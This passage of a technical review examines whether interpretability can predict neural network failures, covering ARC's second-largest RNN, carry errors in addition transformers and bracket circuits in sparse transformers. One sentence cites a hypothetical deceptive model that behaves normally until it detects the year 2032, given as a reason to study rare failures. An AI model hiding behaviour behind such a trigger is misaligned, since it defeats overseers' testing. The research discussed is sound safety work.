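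If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, the new U would be pos(y − x) and the new V would be pos(x − y). ARC built this version by hand, with output weights of 1 and −1. Its D is 2(x − y), so it is always right. The trained network makes errors because its weights are slightly different.

Each neuron outputs either 0 or a weighted total, so D is linear in pieces. Working through the cases gives six regions:

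| x | y | Active neurons | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above rx | U | apx − ay |
| positive | between px and rx | both | (ap + br)x − (a + b)y |
| positive | below px | V | brx − by |
| negative | above sx | U | aqx − ay |
| negative | between qx and sx | both | (aq + bs)x − (a + b)y |
| negative | below qx | V | bsx − by |

The four regions with one active neuron contain no errors. In the top row, for example, y is larger than x, and D is negative as it should be. Mistakes can happen only where both neurons are active, because those two regions contain the line y = x, where the right answer changes. D would change sign exactly on that line only if the coefficients of x and y were equal, but in the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

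The network therefore changes its answer at a line with a slope of 1 + δ instead of 1, where δ is about 1/2,048 in size. Near 45°, changing the slope by δ turns a line by δ/2 radians. That leaves two thin wedges of wrong answers, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. With independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full turn:

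error rate ≈ (2 × δ/2) / 2π = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate such a low rate.

This explanation also does well in surprise accounting. ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1. Comparing the two coefficients in the regions with one active neuron adds 4 bits, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of about 40. ARC says this total "plausibly" matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to tune the near-equalities, but ARC has no separate measurement of how many bits training used.

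This derivation identifies the inputs that fail, which an error rate doesn't. The network goes wrong only when the two numbers have the same sign, differ by less than about 1 part in 2,000, and have the larger one in a particular position. The derivation also shows that doubling both numbers never changes the answer, because every step scales with them. Adding 100 to both can change it, even though the smaller number stays the smaller, because their relative difference shrinks. For pairs spread evenly between 100 and 101, the same formula gives an error rate of about 5%, more than 600 times the original. Running the network on such pairs would also reveal the problem.

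### From 32 parameters to 432

This approach checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence because every neuron can be active or inactive at every step. ARC already considers this approach inadequate for the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to treat similar regions together, and produced two estimates of its accuracy that require different amounts of computation. These estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding, although the analysis was good enough for the researchers to hand-build a version that is 99.99% accurate.

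The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and on the latest number x:

- new neuron 2 = pos(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = pos(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Together they keep a running maximum, as a short sequence shows:

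| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Neuron 2 stores the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 adds any increase. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima help with the task because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. A network that ARC built by hand computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

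That accounts for five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, with errors that grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC could not turn this partial account into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. It has made this an open challenge and would consider success "a major research breakthrough".

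The running maximum isn't enough to predict when the network would fail. It starts at 0, so negative numbers don't change it. If at most one of the ten numbers is positive, the second-largest is negative or zero, and the running maximum can't represent it. That happens in 11 out of 1,024 random sequences, about 1%, so even if the network failed on all of them, they would make up less than a quarter of its errors. If the inputs were centred on −3 instead of 0, nearly every sequence would be like this. Accuracy wouldn't necessarily collapse, though, because neurons 1, 6 and 7 still respond to negative numbers, and nobody has worked out what the remaining 11 neurons would do. A prediction about the invented network in the first section failed similarly because it left out neuron C.

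Readers took up the challenge in the online discussion of AlgZoo. One found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. Martin Keane replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that its errors come from interference from the eight smaller numbers, and it is the best clue so far to which sequences the network gets wrong. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly. He later showed that if you know which neurons are active at each step, you can combine the steps into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions.

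ARC replied that the patterns would have to be derived from the weights, whereas Keane had found them partly by watching the network run. Keane was getting close to an estimate of the accuracy but had not yet produced one. When ARC announced a related contest in May 2026, it still described estimation for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models". ARC sees such work as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, though researchers disagree about whether full understanding is a sensible aim.

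### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof is stricter than an estimate because it guarantees a minimum accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. These transformers have one attention head and no MLP neurons. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

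The most basic proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly gets longer as sequences do. With 64 possible numbers and four places there are 16.8 million sequences, and each extra place multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. If the head always gives the largest number enough extra attention and copies it reliably enough, the network must get whole groups of sequences right, so they don't need separate checks.

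Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 random seeds, with four sequence lengths. They compared the length of each proof with how close its guarantee came to the network's real accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Proof length and tightness are therefore a useful check on an explanation, because a vague or mistaken one leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee.

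The main obstacle was the many small errors, with no apparent pattern, that remained in the weights after the researchers had described the mechanism. These errors may largely cancel out in practice, but to keep a proof short, its author has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer, and these allowances add up from one step to the next. ARC's estimates avoid these allowances by giving up the guarantee. Neither approach necessarily identifies the inputs that fail. For example, a guaranteed accuracy of 90% means that the network is wrong on at most 10% of the inputs covered by the proof, but it doesn't identify which ones.

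### Failures too rare to find by sampling

ARC wants to estimate accuracy from weights largely because some failures are too rare to appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸, and estimating that chance by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could use about three million runs to estimate the three chances separately, then multiply them.

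ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The first version had a loophole, because the advice could simply include the network's average output. ARC closed it by treating part of the input as a "context" and requiring the method to use the same advice to estimate the average output for contexts chosen at random. For the second-largest task, the context might be the first number in the sequence, so the method would have to estimate the network's accuracy when that number is, for example, 3 or −1.

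This is a much stricter requirement than overall accuracy, and an explanation that meets it comes closer to showing where a network fails. Still, the estimates only have to be good on average across contexts, so they could be badly wrong about a rare one. ARC also doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which might be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. A program would use them to calculate a failure rate, and might not describe the inputs on which the network fails.

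So far, ARC has had the most success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of MLP layers with random weights. They started with a statistical summary of all possible inputs, including averages, how pairs of values vary together and more complicated relationships. They then calculated how each layer changes the summary, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

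Wu and colleagues' method has a larger advantage over sampling when events are rare. They also estimated how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold. With 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the event is rarer than 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, their method had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000.

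It does much less well in deeper networks. The contest that ARC announced in May 2026 asked for better estimates for random networks and allowed any method, although ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. Phase 1, which AIcrowd announced in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), then raised the number of layers from 8 to 32. In *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant called jamesrahenry compared the entries with published methods. ARC's method had a 46-fold gain at 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32. The best published entries relied on sampling carefully chosen inputs, and some also used the weights to skip unnecessary calculations.

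In jamesrahenry's update of 18 August, an improved version of ARC's approach had 77% less error than the original at 32 layers, but its error was still about eight times that of the best sampling design in the same test. Another team's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, calls the analytic approach "the wrong branch", although most of the team's effort had gone into it. The census shows that at this depth, reasoning from the weights without sampling is hard even when the weights are random. It can't show which method is best, because many high-scoring contestants published nothing.

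Trained networks are also harder for the method to handle. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that the method keeps only the simplest relationships among neurons, while training can make particular complicated ones important. ARC hopes to track these as training creates them. Recurrent networks like those in AlgZoo are even harder because they use the same weights at every step.

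Some earlier experiments did use trained networks. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests that estimated the chance of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for this selection. Because it runs the model on those inputs, it can also provide examples of the failure.

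Hilton studies rare failures mainly because they can become much more common when the inputs change. A deceptive model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In principle, one could estimate the effect of such a change by repeating the calculation with a description of the new inputs, but Wu and colleagues' method requires that description to be a formula. Text and photographs are usually available only as examples, and Wu and colleagues list handling such inputs among the problems they have yet to solve.

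## Multi-digit addition: a failure on long carries found by analysis

Ordinary addition has rare failures too, on sums where a carry must pass through many columns. In 99,999 + 1, the carry from the last column changes every digit of the answer. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds five-digit numbers, found that it was unreliable on such sums, and explained why. They also wrote that the failure was "predicted by analysis", a claim that needs checking.

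The network has one layer with three attention heads. It reads numbers digit by digit and so has to handle carries, unlike the modular-addition network, which received each number as a single token. It writes the six-digit answer starting from the left, whereas people usually start from the right, where the carries come from. Training covered fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

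### Three columns at a time

Quirke and Barez divide addition into three subtasks, each of which concerns one column of digits:

- add the two digits and drop any carry, so 7 + 8 gives 5
- detect whether the column produces a carry, which it does if the digits add up to 10 or more
- detect whether the digits add up to exactly 9

A column whose digits add up to 9 produces no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives from the right.

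For a digit in the middle of the answer, the network uses three neighbouring columns. One head adds the two digits in that digit's column. Another determines whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to 9 or does neither. A third checks whether the column beyond that produces a carry. These results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways, each of which has one correct answer digit. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised all 60, but say they haven't shown this experimentally.

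On sums without carries, replacing the first head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Ablating all three heads at a single position usually made just one digit of the answer wrong, and ablation before the equals sign had little effect. The network therefore computes the answer one digit per step, after it has processed the whole question.

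The method gives the right answer for 45 + 55:

| Answer digit | Own column | Next column to the right | Column beyond that | Network's digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 0 | adds up to 9 | carries | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 | carries | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

But it fails for 445 + 555:

| Answer digit | Own column | Next column to the right | Column beyond that | Network's digit | Right digit |
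|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | adds up to 9 | no carry of its own | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | adds up to 9 | carries | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | carries | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The method gives 0000 instead of 1000. The thousands digit depends on a carry from the units, one column beyond those the network uses for that digit. In 445 + 554, the thousands, hundreds and tens columns are the same as before, but the total is 999 and the thousands digit should be 0, so no method that uses only those three columns could get both sums right.

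For the middle digits, the failure therefore starts when a carry has to pass through two consecutive columns that each add up to 9. The network handles the two leftmost digits with a different method, which Quirke and Barez did not work out.

### What the researchers knew before the test

Quirke (2023) derived the three subtasks from arithmetic before doing any experiments, in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, a report from a weekend research event. Quirke identified passing a carry through a 9 as the rarest step, but expected the network to learn it eventually and gain the last 5% of accuracy. Quirke also proposed sums for finding the neurons responsible, such as 00550 + 00450. The carry in these sums passes through only one 9, so they would not have exposed the failure.

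Quirke and Barez then split the training loss by type of sum. The loss was much noisier for sums that pass a carry through a 9 than for other sums. Among these sums, it was low for ones like 45 + 55 and high for ones like 445 + 555. They describe what the heads do only after reporting these results, and they present the three-column method as an explanation of them.

The researchers had good reasons to suspect long carries beforehand. Such carries are rare, and they need information from the far right, while the network writes its answer from the left. The researchers had also added extra examples to the training data. But only the three-column method, which came later, explains why one 9 is harmless and two are not. The researchers therefore suspected this failure from the task, confirmed it by measurement and explained it afterwards, rather than predicting it from the mechanism.

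The loss figures don't fit the explanation perfectly either. At the end of training, about three-quarters of the remaining loss came from the tens digit, where the three-column method never makes a mistake. This suggests that long carries weren't the network's only difficulty, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because correct answers given with low confidence also add to the loss.

### Repairing the failure

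In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024, revised 2026), Quirke, Neo and Barez set out to train networks without this fault. They altered 60% of the training questions to include more hard cases, for example by changing digits so that more columns added up to 9. In a one-layer network, including more long carries made training faster but did not lower the loss. Adding a fourth or fifth attention head, or extra tokens between the question and the answer, did not lower it either. The smallest design that helped substantially had two layers with three heads each.

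The mechanism explains this, because every head in a one-layer network reads the original digits and none can use another head's result, even with extra tokens. Heads in a second layer can use the first layer's results to link columns together. With the same random seed, a one-layer network made 12,621 errors in a million questions after 30,000 training steps, and a two-layer network made none after 15,000.

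The one-layer network's error rate also offers a rough check on the three-column method. In a random sum, a column has a 45% chance of producing its own carry and a 10% chance of adding up to 9. A five-digit sum has three places where a carry can be followed by two 9s. If the network used the method for every digit, it would fail on

3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35% of random sums

The measured rate was 1.26%, close to the predicted rate. This comparison assumes that the test questions were random, and it doesn't show that the errors occurred on the expected sums.

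The check is useful because the later paper describes the old network differently. It gives 0901 as the network's answer to 555 + 446, while the three-column method gives 0001. A network would write 0901 if it used only one column to the right to work out each carry. Such a network would also get 45 + 55 wrong and fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums. The original description therefore fits the error rate much better.

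To explain how the more accurate networks deal with long carries, Quirke and colleagues proposed a rule in which each column has one of three values:

- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, because the column can't produce a carry
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, because it must produce one
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9

To combine two columns, the rule keeps the left one's value unless it is U, in which case it takes the right one's. The units column receives no carry, so a 9 there counts as 0. For 445 + 555:

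| Column | Sum of digits | Own value | Carry passed to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | U | 1 |
| Tens | 9 | U | 1 |
| Units | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Adding these carries gives 1 for the thousands digit and turns the two 9s into 0s, so the answer is 1000. For 445 + 554, the units value is 0, every U becomes 0 and the answer is 0999. The rule suits a network that reads from the left, because the network can combine the hundreds and tens into a single U and replace it with 0 or 1 once it has the units value. Quirke and colleagues wrote the rule as a computer program and ran it on a million sums without an error.

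### Testing the three-valued rule

They trained 46 networks: 16 for addition, 7 for subtraction and 23 for both. Of these, 29 made fewer than 10 errors per million questions on each operation they had learned. These handled numbers of up to 13 digits. A network for 14-digit numbers made 199 errors per million questions.

Even a very low error rate on random questions is weak evidence that a network can handle the longest carries. A carry that starts in the units column and passes through all 12 others occurs in only about one in two trillion random 13-digit sums. Deliberately chosen examples, such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, are better evidence, and Quirke and colleagues report that their networks can solve this one.

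An automated search of all 27 accurate addition and mixed networks found components for every step of the rule, arranged so that each could get the information it needed. The rest of the evidence suggests one method with many possible layouts, because different heads did the same job in different networks and some networks had more backups than others. But the search looked only for the steps that the researchers had proposed, so a network could contain all of them and still rely partly on something else.

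The researchers therefore used patching to examine four networks more closely. Changing only the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it, while control patches that kept the carry the same left that digit unchanged. The researchers did not establish that any single head selects the column that decides the carry.

They also tested whether the circuit was sufficient. In a five-digit addition network, they kept 48 of 152 components, counting a head or MLP layer separately at each position, and replaced the others' outputs with averages. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. In a harsher test, which used values from other questions instead of averages, the circuit retained 62%. For addition in two mixed networks, it retained 89% and 92%.

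The results for subtraction were much worse:

| Mixed network | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 89% | about 50% | about 37% |
| 8 digits | 92% | 19% | 66% |

In the six-digit network, the missing components were mainly last-layer heads that passed borrow information to the answer digits. Restoring about ten components brought subtraction back to at least 94%. The original search missed these heads because it ablated one component at a time, and the heads can compensate for one another. Each of these results comes from a single seed, so it isn't clear how often a search misses components this way.

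### Carrying in other small transformers

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) independently found that one layer was not enough to add three-digit numbers perfectly. The one-layer networks' internal activity did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. All six two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy. Their first layer added the digits in each column and sorted the results into those below 10 and those of 10 or more, treating 9 as a special case. A head in the second layer helped determine where a carry was needed, and the final MLP added it.

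Ablation supports this division of labour. Without the final MLP, 86–100% of the digits that needed a carry were exactly one too low, while most other digits stayed correct. Without the deciding head, the networks still added every necessary carry but also added many unnecessary ones.

Kruthoff's main experiments can't confirm the exact point at which a one-layer network fails, because they excluded sums that total 1,000 or more, such as 445 + 555. In the remaining sums, a carry passes through at most one 9. But Kruthoff also trained a two-layer network on four-digit numbers, where a carry can pass through two 9s, and it was again perfect. This supports the later finding that a second layer fixes the fault.

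Longer numbers cause a separate problem. Kruthoff's networks trained on three-digit sums got 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. In one run, accuracy on six-digit sums fell from about 20% to 2% as training on three-digit sums continued, and the attention patterns for the extra columns deteriorated. Adding 100 six-digit sums to a training set of about 150,000 shorter ones raised six-digit accuracy to 93%. Adding longer sums helped much less in networks that write their answers one digit at a time.

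Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, had already shown that such failures depend heavily on how a network represents position. They trained networks on numbers of up to five digits. Networks that learned a separate representation for each absolute position got at most 3.1% of six-digit sums right. Some networks that used the distance between tokens instead scored above 97% on 15-digit sums, but only about 20% on 20-digit ones. The absolute-position networks still failed on longer numbers when the researchers removed carries from the task, so carrying can't have been the main cause of their failure.

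Jelassi and colleagues also sorted one network's errors on 20-digit sums by the number of carries. Almost all occurred in sums with at least three carries, two of them consecutive. This is weak evidence of the fault that Quirke and Barez found, because nearly every random 20-digit sum fits that description. Consecutive carries also don't have to pass through columns whose digits sum to 9. In 777 + 777, every column produces its own carry, and the three-column method gets the sum right. The errors were also concentrated in the two leftmost digits, whereas carries lost between columns that sum to 9 would be spread along the number.

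The order in which a network writes its answer may not fully explain the failure. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer networks to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the leftmost digit of the answer first, even when they had to write the answer backwards. The researchers' explanation is that the first digit of each input helps predict the first digit of the total, while the lower digits become useful only once the network can estimate the carries. When they replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random digit, the network failed to learn the lower ones.

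Carrying is also slow to learn in multiplication. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites a finding by Qiu and colleagues that, in small transformers, the part of the loss due to carrying across several digits settles last and stays noisiest. Large language models may look only one digit ahead when adding, according to *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025).

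### Finding the fault by ordinary testing

Ordinary testing would have found this fault with no more effort than the analysis took. If the three-column method is right, 1,000 random five-digit sums would produce about 13 errors, and anyone who wrote them out in columns could see what they had in common. Someone who knew how carrying works might not even need random sums, since 999 + 1 is an obvious case to try.

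In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test of this kind without analysing any circuits. Because long carries are rare in random sums, they built a test set with at least 500 sums for each carry length. Their networks had first trained on numbers of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to longer sums. The networks that wrote their answers from the right were nearly perfect at every carry length, but those that wrote from the left fell to 80% accuracy when the carry ran through 20 columns.

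Quirke and colleagues found other faults from wrong answers. An early network answered −000000 when asked to subtract a number from itself. Such questions made up only 0.0001% of the six-digit training data, so the researchers raised their share to 0.6%, and they didn't need a circuit to find the problem or choose this remedy.

The same remedy, more examples, was not enough for long carries, and a test score could not have explained why. The three-column method could have explained it in advance, because more examples don't help if the network never uses the column that decides the answer. If Quirke and colleagues had used the method to choose a repair, they might have added a second layer right away.

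## Bracket matching: failures on distracting and unfamiliar sequences

Researchers measured the failure on long carries before they explained it, whereas in one study of brackets the explanation came first. Every opening bracket in a computer program needs a closing one, so a network that writes code has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Researchers at OpenAI found the circuit that one small network uses for this, worked out from it two kinds of input on which the network should fail, and then observed both failures. Another group trained hundreds of networks to judge sequences of brackets and looked for internal patterns they could use to predict how each network would treat unfamiliar sequences, whether or not those patterns caused the behaviour.

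### A network with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and each neuron takes input from the whole running sum. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

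The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as ending a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task when every other component's output was fixed at its average. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Sparse networks had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

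### Counting by averaging

Python encloses a list in square brackets. A list of lists has an outer pair of brackets and another pair for each inner list, so it ends with two closing brackets where a flat list ends with one. Gao and colleagues describe how one of their networks chooses between these endings:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket marks it in the running sum. An attention head in layer 2 turns these marks into a detector, a single number that is high at every opening bracket.
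2. The same head spreads its attention evenly over all the text so far. Its output is therefore the average of the detector, and later layers use this average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold. Its attention can go either to the text or to a fixed alternative with a constant score. When the average is low, almost all the attention goes to the alternative and the head has little effect. When the average is high, the attention goes to the text and the head adds a signal for two closing brackets.

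An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose a network has a detector that outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the network writes two closing brackets whenever the detector's average output is above 0.1. In the examples, each line of code starts with "sizes =" followed by a list, and each word, number and punctuation mark is one token. The third example includes a comment, which Python ignores, made up of a hash sign, the word "see" and a stray opening bracket.

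| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Network closes with | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of 5 numbers | 12 | 1 | 0.083 | one | one |
| Nested list of 5 numbers | 13 | 2 | 0.154 | two | two |
| The comment, then a flat list of 5 numbers | 15 | 2 | 0.133 | two | one |
| Nested list of 12 numbers | 27 | 2 | 0.074 | one | two |

The bracket in the comment is unrelated to the list, but it raises the average above the threshold. In the long list, the other 25 tokens dilute the two brackets until the average falls below it. Every nested list of nine or more numbers fails this way. Flat lists of three numbers or fewer also fail, since one bracket in eight tokens gives an average of 0.125. The invented network can reliably tell the two kinds of list apart only when the text is between 10 and 19 tokens long.

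### Testing the two predictions

Gao and colleagues reasoned in the same way about the real circuit. To test the effect of a stray bracket, they placed a comment containing "Don't get distracted" and an opening bracket above a flat list of five numbers. The network closed the list with two brackets. To test dilution, they gave the whole network, not just the pruned circuit, nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the measure of depth shrank and the probability of the correct ending fell with it, until a single bracket became more probable.

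These are good predictions from mechanism because each specified a kind of input and the wrong answer it would produce. The evidence for dilution is stronger because it covers many list lengths and shows the internal measure changing along with the answer, whereas the comment is a single example.

The circuit predicts that making a list longer, without changing its brackets, should push the network towards too few closing brackets rather than too many. It also explains why two apparently unrelated inputs, comments and long lists, both cause trouble. A programmer could have thought of both tests without knowing the circuit, because comments often contain odd punctuation and long lists are an obvious thing to try, but the direction of the error on long lists is less obvious.

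A later version of the paper adds that long lists also cause errors in dense networks of similar ability. If this is common, researchers could look for faults in a readable sparse network and then test for them in dense networks that they can't read. However, the shared failure does not show that the dense networks also average their brackets, because long lists could cause errors in networks that track brackets in other ways.

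### How far to trust a pruned circuit

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability, partly because computer chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, not a few scattered weights. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and Barez and colleagues still describe keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

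Pruning a network after training would take less compute, but it may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a trained image transformer made its weights more modular without making its circuits simpler. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with extra components that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text, and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to write the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

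Even the sparse circuits are incomplete descriptions. The researchers chose three that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. They treated these as redundant because rescaling two of the remaining signals largely made up for removing them. They also acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs rather than with averages.

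Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with networks trained on short stories. Sparse networks again usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning program could also find circuits for tasks that made no sense. One such task was to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 components did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". The program had apparently built the circuit for the nonsense task from parts that do other work in the full network.

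In another of Drori's tests, the network had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name. There, a circuit can succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two methods give different answers when both names are male or both are female. In those cases, the full network gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on average, so it can't have relied mainly on the opposite of the second name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. Predictions based on such a circuit would include a failure that the full network does not have.

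Drori mostly replaced pruned values with zeros rather than averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. The objection also doesn't invalidate the dilution result, because Gao and colleagues tested that on the whole network. But it means that a failure predicted from a pruned circuit is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the full network.

Studying weights one at a time avoids having to choose a task and prune for it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from MLP layers and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse network had a rule that held up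 reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense networks. This supports the claim that sparse networks are easier to interpret, though most of the sparse network's nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li and colleagues did not try to derive failures from a circuit. They trained their 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of round brackets, using training data that fitted two different rules:

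- The equal-count rule accepts a sequence if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, there are never more closing brackets than opening ones.

The balance is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Both rules require it to end at 0, but the nesting rule also requires that it never go below 0.

| Sequence | Balance after each bracket | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule |
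|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| ((() | 1, 2, 3, 2 | reject | reject |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject |

The training data contained only sequences on which the rules agree, like the first two in the table, so a network could get every example right with either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out sequences of the same kind. The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay, starting weights and order of training examples.

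Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 sequences like the third one, with equal counts but improper nesting. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects all of these sequences, while one that follows the equal-count rule accepts them all. Sixty-six networks, 61 of them with a single layer, accepted every sequence. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%, but only three rejected them all. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely.

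### Attention patterns that forecast the rule

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention on familiar sequences. They measured how much attention each head gave to every bracket from the marker after the last bracket, where the network classifies the sequence. They call a position a violation if the balance there is below 0, as it is at the third bracket of `())(`. Familiar sequences can also contain violations, as long as they have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

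A head tracks violations in a sequence if a single cut-off separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions, whichever group gets more. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the sequences that contain both kinds of position. Such a head distinguishes the positions that matter for the nesting rule, even though the network doesn't need that rule on its training data.

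Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar sequences. The absence of a hierarchical head was a less reliable guide, because 32% of the networks that rejected more than half did not have one.

The researchers also tested their predictors on held-out networks. They scored each predictor by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen network from the group that follows the nesting rule higher than one from outside that group. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In one test, they fitted the predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. In another, they held out all 30 networks with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

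| Information used | Random held-out networks | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

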